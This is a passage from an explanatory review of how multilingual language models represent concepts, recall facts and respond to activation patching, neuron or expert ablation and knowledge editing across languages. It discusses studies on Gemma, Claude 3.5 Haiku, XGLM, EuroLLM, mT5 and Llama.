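The researchers also added the average outputs of these heads to the model's hidden states while it processed a sentence without instructions or examples. Using about 1% of the heads from each group made Gemma-3 12B translate roughly as well as it did with an explicit instruction. Vectors from the meaning heads worked almost equally well when they came from a different language pair, except when the target was a language the model handles badly, such as Wolof. Each vector is an average over many sentences, so it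 can't contain the meaning of any one of them. It probably represents the operation of writing something with the same meaning, which carries over between languages.

When the researchers switched off 1% of the model's language heads, it could no longer keep to the target language and mixed several languages in one sentence. The exception was translation into English, where the model continued to write English.

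### Opposites in Claude 3.5 Haiku

English also appeared as a default in a larger commercial model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied their company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it unfinished sentences in English, French and Chinese that called for the opposite of "small".

Their method replaces the model's MLPs with a more readable approximation made of 30 million features. A feature is a component active on only a few inputs that often corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as smallness. For each prompt, the researchers calculated how the active features influence one another and the answer, then removed the less important features to leave a graph of the main steps.

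The three graphs were very similar. Features for smallness and opposites led to features for largeness, while other features tracked the language of the prompt and helped select a word in that language. Of the 27 features in the groups that the researchers considered multilingual, 20 were active in all three prompts. Only 10 were important enough to remain in all three graphs, so the model relied on the shared features to different degrees in different languages.

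The researchers then changed the features in the original model:

| Part of the task | Change | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Features for opposites replaced by features for synonyms | A synonym of "small" in the prompt language |
| Input word | Features for smallness replaced by features for heat | The opposite of "hot" in the prompt language |
| Language | Language features replaced by those of another language | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

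As with BOOK and LEMON, the researchers could change meaning and language separately, and here they could also change the operation. The synonym features came from an English prompt but also changed the answer in French and Chinese. This required about four times their normal activation, and the researchers used six times. This shows that the later layers respond to these features similarly in all three languages, but an ordinary run never activates them so strongly. The heat features also came from an English prompt, so repeating both swaps with features from Chinese prompts would show whether English features have an advantage.

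Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the features are genuinely multilingual but that English is the default output. The multilingual features for largeness tend to raise the scores of "large" and "big" directly, while their effect on French and Chinese words depends more on other features that produce a specific word in a specific language. An English quotation mark acts mainly by suppressing features that would otherwise lower the English word's score.

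This could also explain why the logit lens, which skips the later layers, shows English words in other models. If a shared concept connects directly to its English word but reaches the Chinese word only through later features, the lens will show the English word even if the model never uses that word as an intermediate step.

To see whether such sharing is common, the researchers compared the features active on paragraphs with those active on their translations. A paragraph and its translation shared more features than two unrelated paragraphs did, especially in the middle layers. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the proportion of shared features was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. Anthropic suggests that Claude can therefore learn something in one language and use it in another, which is plausible, though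 none of these experiments tested it.

The graphs are also incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their examples from these successes. In the "small" example, an important part of the step to "large" works by changing which tokens the attention heads attend to, which the method can't trace. We therefore understand the features before and after this step better than the step itself.

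### From common nouns to facts

Dumas and colleagues came closest to testing factual recall when they asked Llama-2-7B to write definitions. They gave the model several words with their definitions, then a new word, and replaced the new word's states with the average states for a different concept. If that concept was LEMON, for example, the model should define a lemon.

An embedding model measured how similar the generated definitions were to BabelNet's. Definitions based on patched states scored at least as well as those the model wrote when it saw the word itself. States averaged over several languages did slightly better than states from one language. A model needs knowledge of lemons to describe one as a sour yellow fruit, so the averaged state must give access to at least some of that knowledge. But similarity is a poor measure of accuracy, since a vague description of a fruit could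 also score well. The concepts were also everyday objects, which a model can learn about separately in any language with enough training text.

A model could store rarer facts separately for each language even if the concept part of its hidden state is shared. The states for "Canada" and 加拿大 would still differ in their language part, and an MLP could respond to the combination of concept and language. It could then retrieve Ottawa as the capital for the English name and Toronto for the Chinese one.

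The experiments make it less likely that the Canada error came from selecting the wrong output language. When Dumas and colleagues changed only the output language, the answer changed from Chinese to Italian but still meant "lemon". If factual recall works similarly, a model that made only a language-selection error would answer a Chinese question with "Ottawa", not 多伦多 (Toronto).

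## Patching factual prompts: which steps of recall depend on language

Unlike a translation prompt, which contains the word whose meaning the model must express, a factual prompt requires the model to supply missing information. Fierro and colleagues first tested how much of the account of recall in English applies to multilingual models, then patched hidden states between factual prompts to find when the language of the question starts to matter.

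### Models and facts

Their three models were all trained on deliberately multilingual text. XGLM (2021) has 7.5 billion parameters and 32 layers, and EuroLLM (2024) has 9 billion parameters and 42 layers. Both process a prompt the way Llama does. The third, mT5-xl (2021), has 3.7 billion parameters, with 24 layers in its encoder and 24 in its decoder. The encoder reads the whole sentence, with a gap where the answer belongs. The decoder then writes the answer, using the encoder's output through a step called cross-attention.

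The facts come from mParaRel, a dataset of Wikidata facts with several sentence templates for each relation. Fierro and colleagues removed prompts that give the answer away, such as "Microsoft Outlook is developed by". They kept a fact only if the model completed at least one template with the right answer. XGLM did so for 1,812 of 4,147 facts in English (43.7%) but for only 6 of 1,790 in Japanese. The researchers therefore dropped Japanese, Hebrew and Persian for XGLM and EuroLLM, and Korean for XGLM only. This left English, Spanish, Vietnamese, Turkish, Russian, Ukrainian and Arabic for both models. They kept all 11 languages for mT5, with 358 to 1,543 facts in each.

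Keeping only correct answers makes sense for tracing how recall works, but the results then can't show where it goes wrong.

### Three measurements

Causal tracing is the noise-and-restore experiment that Meng and colleagues developed for GPT-2 XL. It measures the indirect effect of the restored part on the answer:

IE = P(o | noise, one part restored) − P(o | noise)

Here o is the first token of the model's original answer. Fierro and colleagues restored attention or MLP outputs in 12% of the layers at a time (five layers in EuroLLM). They based their main conclusions on the same calculation with logits, because probabilities exaggerated the importance of some tokens.

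Attention knockout cuts the last token's links to a group of other tokens, here over 18% of the layers at a time, and measures the relative change in the answer's probability:

change = [P(o | links cut) − P(o)] / P(o)

The extraction rate shows which component writes the answer. An extraction event occurs at layer j if the logit lens, applied only to what attention or the MLP adds to the last token n, gives the final answer as the top word:

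argmax U a(n, j) = o, or argmax U m(n, j) = o

The rate is the share of prompts with such an event at that layer.

| | GPT-2 XL, English | XGLM | EuroLLM | mT5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MLPs at the subject's last token** | Strong effect in early and middle layers | No such effect | Strong effect in early layers | Strong effect in all encoder layers |
| **Components that matter just before the end** | Mainly attention | Attention and MLPs | Attention and MLPs | Attention and MLPs |
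| **When the last token needs the subject** | Late | Late | Late | Late |
| **When it needs the other words** | Before the subject | Mostly early, but until the end | Early and again late | Early and again late |
| **What writes the answer** | Mainly attention | Mainly MLPs, but attention in English | Mainly MLPs, but attention in English | Mainly cross-attention |

Much of the account of factual recall in English also applies to other languages, and within each model, tracing and knockout gave similar results for all languages. XGLM lacks the early MLP effect even on English prompts, so this difference comes from the model rather than the language.

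The larger role of late MLPs is the most interesting departure. An MLP might only repeat an answer that attention has already written, so Fierro and colleagues counted the MLP extraction events with no earlier attention event. In most languages, the MLPs still did much of the extraction. But the measure counts only the word the model finally writes. If attention extracted "Ottawa" for a Russian prompt and an MLP converted it to "Оттава", the measure would record an event for the MLP and none for attention. English needs no such conversion, which might explain why attention dominates there. Counting English answers in attention's updates on Russian prompts would test this.

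Knockout has a different weakness. In "La capital de Alemania es", the words around the subject show both what the question asks and that the answer should be in Spanish. Cutting the links to those words removes both pieces of information, which might be why the words matter early and again late.

### Changing one thing at a time

Patching can separate the two. Fierro and colleagues patched the last token's hidden state from a source prompt into a target prompt, one layer at a time, as Dumas and colleagues did for word translation. Later layers could still read the target prompt's subject. The answer then shows what the inserted state contained:

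| Source prompt | Target prompt | What each answer would mean |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is | The language spoken in Germany is | "German": nothing transferred. "Berlin": the relation did. "Paris": the complete answer did. |
| France's capital is | La capital de Alemania es | "Berlín": neither language nor answer transferred. "Berlin": the output language did. "París": the answer did, without its language. "Paris": both did. |
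| France's capital is | El idioma oficial de Francia es | "francés": nothing transferred. "París": the relation did. "French": the output language did. "Paris": both did, or the complete answer. |

The first pair keeps the language fixed. Across 1,000 such pairs, patching at later layers changed the output from answers like "Berlin" to answers like "Paris", and the change came at the layers where the extraction rate peaked. If the last token had already held the answer in a form that the logit lens can't read, patches at earlier layers should have produced "Paris" too. The extraction event therefore seems to mark where the answer arrives, not just where it becomes readable.

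Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, found the same order in four other models with English prompts, some of which asked for plurals or past tenses instead of facts. He defined the onset of a step as the first of two consecutive tested layers where patching transferred it in more than 40% of cases. The relation's onset was at layer 6 and the answer's at layer 18 in Llama-3.2-3B, compared with layers 16 and 32 in Qwen2.5-3B. With a 50% threshold, the gap between the two steps shrank to between 4 and 10 layers in the four models, but the order stayed the same.

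Agarwal also patched the token that names the subject. In early layers, this changed the answer to the new subject's in 90–100% of cases, compared with about 2.4% for patching the last token. The model can evidently identify France long before information about France reaches the last token.

### When the output language arrives

In the second condition of Fierro and colleagues, the relation stays fixed while the language and the subject change. The table gives the number of pairs that produced the target's answer in English, as in "Berlin":

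| Language of the target prompt | XGLM | EuroLLM | mT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 197 of 759 (26.0%) | 258 of 755 (34.2%) | 168 of 780 (21.5%) |
| Vietnamese | 288 of 836 (34.4%) | 136 of 843 (16.1%) | 167 of 825 (20.2%) |
| Turkish | 158 of 961 (16.4%) | 232 of 914 (25.4%) | 208 of 794 (26.2%) |
| Russian | 420 of 817 (51.4%) | 525 of 827 (63.5%) | 284 of 787 (36.1%) |
| Ukrainian | 194 of 911 (21.3%) | 572 of 915 (62.5%) | 271 of 852 (31.8%) |
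| Korean | – | 750 of 991 (75.7%) | 240 of 743 (32.3%) |
| Arabic | 327 of 828 (39.5%) | 564 of 858 (65.7%) | 247 of 774 (31.9%) |

Answers like "París", where the inserted state determined the answer but the target prompt determined the language, were much rarer, with a share below 1% for most languages and never above 8.7%. The inserted state often determined only the output language, while the target prompt still determined the answer. Fierro and colleagues conclude that the output language reaches the last token just before extraction begins.

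At earlier layers, in the middle of XGLM and EuroLLM, inserting the English state barely lowered the probability of "Berlín" and even raised it for some languages. A state formed by "France's capital is" can therefore replace one formed by "La capital de Alemania es" at these layers. The state seems to represent that the prompt asks for a capital, in a form that works in either language.

These percentages are less precise than the number of pairs suggests, because XGLM answered only 213 Ukrainian facts correctly and the 911 Ukrainian pairs must reuse many of them. The source prompt was always in English, so an answer of "Berlin" could mean that the patch removed the Spanish signal and the model fell back on English. In word translation, Dumas and colleagues got an Italian answer in a prompt that called for Chinese, which a fallback to English can't explain. Repeating the factual experiment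 with French source prompts would show whether that explanation can be ruled out for recall too.

### Relation before language

The third condition keeps the subject fixed and changes the language and the relation. In each cell below, the first number is the share of answers like "París", where only the relation transferred, and the second is the share like "French", where only the language did:

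| Language of the target prompt | XGLM | EuroLLM | mT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 18.0% / 3.7% | 41.7% / 2.8% | 0.8% / 7.6% |
| Vietnamese | 9.1% / 6.6% | 3.9% / 8.0% | 1.0% / 12.3% |
| Turkish | 36.4% / 6.0% | 56.9% / 4.5% | 2.9% / 9.3% |
| Russian | 64.8% / 4.1% | 61.7% / 9.3% | 6.3% / 8.9% |
| Ukrainian | 17.1% / 17.1% | 66.0% / 2.3% | 3.7% / 9.0% |
| Korean | – | 71.4% / 5.1% | 2.4% / 12.1% |
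| Arabic | 40.1% / 1.9% | 52.8% / 0.8% | 1.9% / 7.5% |

The patch probably produced "París" by carrying over the relation. Because both prompts are about France, it could instead have carried over the finished answer without its language, but the second condition showed that this rarely happens. In XGLM and EuroLLM, the relation therefore reaches the last token before the output language does.

The two exceptions are Ukrainian in XGLM and Vietnamese in EuroLLM, languages that the models' official training mixes leave out. The order could depend on training in the language, but the exceptions are based on 6 pairs against 6 and 4 against 8, which is too few to tell.

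In mT5, neither outcome was common. Fierro and colleagues place the relation's arrival at decoder layers 15–21 and the language's at layers 15–19, with extraction peaking at layers 19 and 22. They suggest that the decoder does not need to read in stages, because the encoder's finished output is available at every layer. They draw no conclusion about the order, but the language transferred alone more often than the relation did in all ten languages they tested with mT5, including Hebrew, Persian and Japanese. If there is an order, it may therefore be the reverse of the one in XGLM and EuroLLM.

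### The last token as a function

Fierro and colleagues interpret the last token's state shortly before extraction as a function vector. In the second example, it would represent "give the capital, in English". The later layers apply this operation to whatever subject the prompt contains, so with "Alemania" they produce "Berlin". XGLM and EuroLLM build the function in two stages, first "give the capital" and then "in English".

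The term originally refers to a vector that researchers construct from attention heads. Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, explain the procedure. For a task t, they select the set A of heads that do most to restore the right answer after they have shuffled the solutions in the prompt's examples. They then add up the average outputs of these heads:

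v(t) = Σ ā(head, t), summed over the heads in A

A complete hidden state can contain much more than such a sum, including an incomplete answer, so Fierro and colleagues use the term more loosely.

Other studies support the idea that an operation can be separate from its output language. Laiyk and colleagues built translation vectors from English words paired with words from one other language (French, German or Spanish). They added these vectors to three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters as the models processed single English words. The correct translations moved up the ranking in all ten languages tested. For "password", the Spanish, Chinese, Japanese and Czech words all became more likely in Llama-3.2-3B, though Spanish gained 21 percentage points and the others less than one each. This suggests that the vector mostly represents translation in general, although a higher rank doesn't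 mean that the model would write the word. For emotion detection, *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports very similar vectors across five languages, with cosines of 0.94 to 0.96 in Qwen3-8B and 0.85 to 0.93 in Llama-3.1-8B.

If a function formed in English works on "Alemania", the subject's hidden state must contain the country's attributes in a form that the function can use. Fierro and colleagues conclude that the representation of the subject is largely independent of language. This result is good evidence about hidden states but, like the mixing test of Schut and colleagues, it can't show that the model stores each fact only once. The experiment also uses only facts that the model could already recall in the language of the target prompt.

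The same method could help researchers study failures. If a model names "Toronto" as Canada's capital in Chinese but "Ottawa" in English, a researcher could take the last token's state from an English prompt about another country's capital and insert it into the Chinese prompt about 加拿大 (Canada). If the model then wrote "Ottawa", the subject's state would contain the right capital, and the fault would lie in how the capital is requested in Chinese or in conversion. If it wrote "Toronto", the fault would more likely lie in what the model retrieves for the Chinese name.

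### Why translation seems to reverse the order

Dumas and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B settles the output language of a translation before the concept. Both groups describe this as the opposite of the order in factual recall, but they are mostly comparing different steps:

| | Operation | Output language | Content of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Factual recall in XGLM and EuroLLM** | Arrives in the middle layers | Arrives just before extraction | Arrives during extraction |
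| **Word translation in Llama-2-7B** | Translation in both prompts, so not tested | From about layer 12 | From about layer 17 |

The concept in a translation corresponds to the answer in factual recall, not to the relation. "Limone" in the translation experiment and "Berlin" in the factual one both take their content from the target prompt and their language from the source prompt. In both tasks, the model determines the output language before the content of the answer. The order seems reversed only when the relation in factual recall is compared with the concept in translation.

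Translation and factual prompts may still differ in how early the model identifies the output language. A translation prompt names the language just before the missing word, as in "Français:", after five examples in the same format, whereas a factual prompt indicates it only through the words it is written in. Naming the language at the end of factual prompts would test whether this difference matters. The models also differ, since Llama-2 was trained mostly on English text. A fair comparison would run both tasks on the same model and vary the operation in the translation prompts.

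Absolute layer numbers are a poor way to compare languages because they depend on how the answer is split into tokens. According to *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), single-token answers first appear around layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 in Llama-3-8B, while the first token of a longer answer appears around layer 25 in both. If names take more tokens in one language, the model could therefore seem to extract answers at a later layer in that language, even if it recalls the facts in the same way.

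### Does the answer still form in English first?

Fierro and colleagues conclude that extraction depends on language because information about the output language arrives before extraction. This seems to conflict with Lu and colleagues' account, in which Llama finds an English answer and then translates it, and with Wang and colleagues' account, in which the language changes in the final layers.

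The accounts are compatible if a model represents the output language before using it to choose a word. Patching shows when the state at the last token contains the instruction "in Russian". In the logit lens, that state could still be closest to "Ottawa" until late MLPs convert it to the Russian word.

States in different languages could contain such an instruction and still be as similar as they are. Wang and colleagues measured a cosine of around 0.8 between them. Suppose two states have equal length, and each is the sum of a shared part and a language part, with the language parts at right angles to the shared part and to each other. The language part then accounts for about 20% of each state's squared length, which could easily be enough to specify Russian.

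The patching results count against a stricter version of the English-first account, in which the model finds the answer before the last token has any information about the output language. If that were true, a hidden state from the right layer of the English prompt should supply Paris as the answer, and the rest of the Spanish prompt should turn it into "París", but this almost never happened. The test is less decisive than one with a Russian or Arabic source prompt, because the model can choose an English word early when the source prompt is in English.

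The models may also differ. Much of the evidence for an English stage comes from Llama, which Fierro and colleagues did not test. Wang and colleagues found a mixture of languages in the middle layers of BLOOM, which was trained more evenly across languages. EuroLLM could have the same order of steps as Llama without passing through a state closest to an English word.

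## Localisation and editing: whether a fact is stored once

Patching shows that hidden states are similar across languages, but two separate stores can produce the same hidden state. An MLP consists of thousands of neurons, and its output is a weighted sum of one vector per neuron:

m = Σ f(k(i) · x) v(i), summed over all neurons i

Here x is the MLP's input, k(i) is the pattern that neuron i responds to, and v(i) is the vector that the neuron adds to the hidden state. The function f gives weak matches little weight. Llama and other newer models calculate the weights in a slightly more complicated way. The hidden states for "Canada" and 加拿大 still differ in their language part, so a different neuron could respond to each name and both could add the same vector for Ottawa. Patching between English and Chinese would then work perfectly, even though the model stores the fact twice.

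A test of whether a fact is stored once therefore has to change the model's parameters. If the fact is stored once, disabling or editing the parameters that store it should change the answer in every language. The change also has to be specific to that fact. Switching off the attention heads that extract capitals would affect the answer for Canada in every language, but it would also affect the answer for Spain, so it would show that the languages share a mechanism for extracting capitals, not that they share a stored fact.

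### Knowledge neurons in older models

The first studies to look across languages for the parameters that store a fact used models that are now mostly of historical interest. In *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models*, Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba examined multilingual BERT, which has 12 layers, using sentences with a blank, such as "William Pitt the Younger used to work in ___". They counted a neuron as active for a fact if its value at the blank was far from its average for other facts with the same relation. This excludes neurons that respond to any sentence about where someone worked.

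They then compared the 50 most active neurons in each pair of languages, using the same overlap ratio as for correct answers. If two languages share 25 of their 50 neurons, the ratio is 25/75 = 0.33. For the sentence about Pitt, English and German had similar active neurons, as did Indonesian and Malay, but the two pairs differed. Averaged over many facts, the similarities did not follow geography, and the researchers concluded that how many neurons two languages share depends largely on the fact.

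One study distinguishes three patterns in how multilingual models store and acquire facts. A fact is "language-independent" if each language uses its own neurons, which is the opposite of what the term usually means. It is "shared" if languages use the same neurons and the model could have learned the fact from text in each of them. It is "transferred" if the model gets the fact right in a language whose training text doesn't contain it.

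To identify transferred facts, the researchers searched the Wikipedia text that multilingual BERT had learned from. They treated a fact as present if they found both the subject and the answer in that language's Wikipedia. Zhao and colleagues sorted the facts that the model predicted correctly without such a source:

| Type of fact | Example | Average share |
|---|---|---|
| Answer shares tokens with the subject | Sega Sports R&D is owned by Sega | 25.8% |
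| Name suggests the answer | The native language of Go Hyeon-jeong is Korean | 22.0% |
| Neither | *Crime & Punishment* originally aired on NBC | 52.2% |

Almost half of the apparent transfer may therefore be guesswork based on names. The remaining 52.2% probably overestimates real transfer, since NBC is a good guess for an American television programme. The search can also miss a name with an unusual spelling, or find two names in a Wikipedia that never states the connection between them.

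A more basic weakness of the neuron comparison is that the researchers observed the neurons but didn't disable them. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, did intervene. They worked with multilingual BERT and mGPT, a model for 61 languages. They scored each neuron's contribution to the right answer by gradually raising its value from a baseline and adding up the effects on the answer's probability. Neurons among the highest-scoring for both the English and Chinese versions of a fact were called "language-independent knowledge neurons". In this study, the term means that the languages share the neurons.

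Most of these neurons were in the last one or two layers. Chen and colleagues strengthened or suppressed them and measured how much the probability of the right answer changed, divided by the change for an unrelated fact. The scores below add the ratio for strengthening to the ratio for suppression:

| Neurons changed | English, BERT | English, mGPT | Chinese, BERT | Chinese, mGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
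| On both lists | 2.36 | 2.54 | 7.18 | 8.87 |
| From the other language's list | 2.14 | 2.40 | 2.29 | 2.35 |
| From each language's list in turn | 3.80 | 4.29 | 4.09 | 3.65 |

If a change affected the intended fact no more than an unrelated one, each ratio would be 1 and the score would be 2. The shared neurons were therefore quite specific to their facts in Chinese but barely so in English. Changing one language's neurons had little specific effect on the other language. That counts against a single store, although some neurons clearly matter in both languages. The study does not report how many of a fact's neurons are on both lists.

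Chen and colleagues also found pairs of neurons that act as backups for each other. Suppressing either one makes little difference to the answer, but suppressing both makes it much less likely. They found such pairs in English-only BERT and GPT-2 too, so a model can hold a fact more than once even within one language. This makes it harder to test whether a fact is stored once, because disabling one copy may not change the answer in any language.

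### Experts in two newer models

Many recent models replace the MLP in each layer with a mixture of experts, a set of smaller MLPs. A component called the router scores the experts and chooses a few to process each token. Experts are convenient for localisation because researchers can switch them off by changing the router's scores.

In *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) used inconsistent answers across languages to find the experts that matter for a fact. They studied two models from 2025, Qwen3-30B-A3B and the 106-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air. In each layer, the router selects eight of 128 experts per token. They asked 783 questions from three datasets, including ECLeKTic, in 12, 31 or 42 languages.

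| Outcome across languages | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 9 | 6 |
| Always wrong | 292 | 358 |
| Mixed | 482 (62%) | 419 (54%) |

For every question with a mixed outcome, they compared the experts that the model used in languages where it was right with those it used where it was wrong. They first averaged each expert's weight p over all tokens of the question and answer, then subtracted the expert's usual weight in that language:

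Δ(expert, question, language) = p(expert, question, language) − mean of p over all questions in that language

The subtraction removes experts that specialise in a particular language, such as Bengali. The researchers also left out the first and last layers and about 5% of experts that were important for many questions. They used a Mann–Whitney test, which compares ranks, to check whether each remaining expert's Δ was higher in the languages with right answers. The medians also had to differ by a minimum amount, and the researchers kept at most 25 experts per question.

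This method found experts for 381 questions in GLM and 325 in Qwen, averaging 20.4 and 16.7 experts per question out of roughly 6,000. The researchers then switched off a question's experts and asked it again in every language. For comparison, they switched off the experts for a different question, or the same number of random experts.

| | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers lost, question's own experts off | 48.0% | 35.5% |
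| Right answers lost, another question's experts off | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| Right answers lost, random experts off | 5.0% | 4.4% |
| Questions with no right answer left in any language | 69 of 381 (18%) | 38 of 325 (12%) |

The effect is clearly specific to the question and surprisingly large for such a small part of the model. This is good evidence that languages share some of the parameters they need for a fact. But only the last row comes close to testing for a single store, and even that row may overstate the evidence. With 31 languages, the test can identify an expert when only one answer is right, because that answer has a 1/31 chance (about 3%) of ranking first. Losing that one answer would then count as losing the fact in every language.

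Some answers stayed right after the researchers switched off experts, but this doesn't prove that the models have a second store for another language. Some wrong answers also became right (3.9% in GLM and 3.4% in Qwen). The researchers infer that the models can sometimes reach a fact by another route, which may also explain why many of the right answers stayed right.

Bandarkar and colleagues say that the experts they found matter for retrieval but may not store the fact. Some could help to recognise the subject. Others could handle the name of the answer, because the averages include the answer's own tokens, which differ between right and wrong answers. Making the router favour these experts did not improve the models' answers. In languages where recall fails, the hidden state may lack something that the experts need as input.

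The method also selects for facts that the model recalls less reliably, because it can't be used on a fact that the model gets right in every language. Disabling experts was much less effective when the model was right in more than 80% of languages. Facts that a model recalls reliably may be stored in more places, or in a different way.

Some of this fragility has nothing to do with language. Bandarkar and colleagues wrote ten English paraphrases of each of the 250 questions from one dataset. Even with all 11 versions in English, GLM had mixed outcomes on 76 questions and Qwen on 125. The experts identified from these English versions were also specific to the questions, but disabling them removed fewer right answers (34.5% in GLM and 18.2% in Qwen). A mixed outcome across languages is therefore not by itself evidence that a fact is stored more than once.

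### One edit in two languages

Editing tests the same question from the other side, by giving a fact a new answer in one language and then asking about it in others. Suppose a researcher wants Llama to name Montreal as the capital of Canada. ROME treats the second weight matrix of an MLP, W, as a memory. At the last token of "Canada", the neurons' activations form a vector k, the key, and the MLP's output is Wk. ROME first searches for a vector r that makes the model write "Montreal" when added to this output. It then changes the weights by

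ΔW = r kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

where C is the average of kkᵀ over a large amount of ordinary text and serves to protect other facts. With the English key, the change adds exactly r. With the key k′ of the Chinese name 加拿大, it adds

ΔW k′ = α r, where α = kᵀC⁻¹k′ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The Chinese question receives the full edit if α is 1 and none of it if α is 0. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, measured α for English edits at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B. The average for Chinese was 0.086, so an average edit would push the Chinese answer towards Montreal less than a tenth as strongly as the English one.

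The push may also be in the wrong direction. Verma and colleagues calculated r′, the vector that an edit made directly in the other language would add, and split it into a part parallel to r and a part perpendicular to it. An English edit can supply only the parallel part.

| Language of the question | α | Part of r′ along r | Part of r′ at right angles | Success with ROME | Success with AlphaEdit |
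|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50.8% | 97.0% |
| German | 0.212 | 0.470 | 0.913 | 72.6% | 89.6% |
| Hindi | 0.025 | 0.231 | 0.901 | 49.6% | 58.7% |
| Urdu | 0.015 | 0.197 | 0.882 | 46.7% | 54.1% |
| Chinese | 0.086 | 0.297 | 0.966 | 33.6% | 57.9% |

The two parts are measured relative to the length of r. The geometric values are for ROME. AlphaEdit is a newer method that restricts edits to directions that existing facts hardly use. The success rates come from CounterFact, a dataset of deliberately false facts. An edit counts as successful if the new answer becomes more likely than the original one.

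This is a lenient measure. ROME's edits were made in English but did better in German, so the model probably already gave some of the new answers a higher probability than the old ones in German. AlphaEdit gives a fairer comparison because its edits worked in English. They carried over well to German, but the 54–59% for the other three languages is close to the 50% expected by chance. MEMIT, which edits many facts at once, succeeded in only 5.2% of English cases, so its failures in other languages are not evidence about how facts are stored.

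The large part at right angles does not prove that there are separate stores, because r and r′ also make the model write different words, "Montreal" and 蒙特利尔. Many different vectors could make the model write either word. Comparing edits for two English wordings of the same question would show how much of the difference is due to language. For Chinese, the averages in the table give a cosine of about 0.29 between r and r′, compared with about 0.02 for two typical random vectors of 4,096 numbers.

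Verma and colleagues also tried to make the languages' hidden states more similar through further training. This raised α from 0.086 to 0.579 for Chinese and from 0.212 to 0.858 for German. But the success rate of ROME edits rose only from 33.6% to 39.5% in Chinese, and it fell from 72.6% to 61.2% in German. The part of r′ at right angles to r remained large. Different keys are therefore only one reason why edits fail to carry over. The researchers state that their results do not rule out shared representations.

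### Edits in both directions

If English were the model's only store, edits made in another language might fail while English edits spread everywhere. Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026), in *CLM-Bench*, edited facts in both Chinese and English. Their 1,010 facts come mainly from Chinese culture, such as history and literature, and they wrote the Chinese versions first. They made 1,000 edits at a time with MEMIT, which worked much better here. The scores give the share of answer tokens that match the new answer:

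| Model | Language of the edits | Score in Chinese | Score in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Chinese | 63.2% | 19.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | English | 44.4% | 75.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | Both | 63.2% | 72.7% |
| Qwen2-7B | Chinese | 67.6% | 22.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | English | 46.6% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2-7B | Both | 63.9% | 82.1% |

English edits probably transferred almost nothing to Chinese, even though the score in Chinese after those edits was 44.4%. Another method, PMET, gave Llama-3 scores of 42–43% in Chinese and about 20% in English, whichever language the researchers edited. PMET's edits apparently had no effect, so its scores suggest what share of tokens match without any edit. Compared with those scores, neither English nor Chinese edits had much effect on the other language.

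Making too many edits at once doesn't explain the independence either. With batches of only ten facts, Chinese edits in Llama-3 scored 73.0% in Chinese and 21.0% in English. Hu and colleagues could also give the same fact one new answer in Chinese and a different one in English. This is hard to reconcile with a lexical English pivot, in which the Chinese question would have to retrieve the new English answer. Qwen2 and Llama-3 behaved alike, although Qwen2's training text contains much more Chinese.

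Ifergan and colleagues covered more languages, though with older models. They edited 500 facts in each of 13 languages, using only facts that the model could already recall, and required the exact new answer. Languages with the same script shared edits far more often than others did:

- In Mistral-7B, an average of 37.6% of successful edits carried over between languages with the same script.
- In BLOOM-7B, which had the highest rate between different scripts, the average was 8.4%, although 28% of Italian edits carried over to Hindi.
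- In a version of Mistral with further training on Hebrew, edits worked in 90% of cases within Hebrew, but only 10% of these carried over to English. From English to Hebrew, the rate was 6%.

Consistent answers across two languages were a poor predictor of whether an edit made in one would carry over to the other. Models gave the same answer more often across a Cyrillic-script and a Latin-script language than across two Cyrillic-script languages, but edits carried over more often between the Cyrillic-script languages.

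Script matters for at least two reasons that have little to do with storage. "Canada" is spelled the same in English and Italian, so the keys are more likely to match. If the new answer is also spelled the same in both languages, the model doesn't have to convert it. An exact-match test between English and Hebrew can fail at either step, even if both languages use the same stored fact.

The editing method also affects how well edits transfer between languages. *Edit Once, Update Everywhere* (2025) reports a large improvement in transfer between English and Chinese in Llama-2-7B-chat with a method designed for cross-lingual transfer. *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints* (2025) reports that edits made in one language can spread to others. In one of its examples, an English edit changes Carl Sagan's employer to the BBC,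 and the model is then asked a question in Spanish. A low transfer rate therefore depends on both the model and the editing method.

### Why an edit does not locate a fact

Even a successful edit is weaker evidence than it seems. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared two measurements for 652 facts that GPT-J could recall in English. Causal tracing showed at which layers restoring the MLP's output brought back the right answer. ROME then edited the same facts at different layers, with success measured as

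[P(new answer after edit) − P(new answer before edit)] / [1 − P(new answer before edit)]

The correlation between tracing results and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual layer for ROME in this model, and close to zero in most other layers. It should have been positive if facts were easiest to edit where tracing locates them. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last.

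An edit can evidently override a fact without changing the place where the model stores it. If the representation of "Canada" passes through layer 6, an edit there can make the model name Montreal as the capital, even if later layers still store Ottawa. So when an English edit changes the German answer, this shows that the two questions produce similar states at the edited layer, but the original fact could still be stored once or separately for each language. If the German answer doesn't change, the fact could also be stored either way, because the German question may produce a state too different from the English one to trigger the edit.

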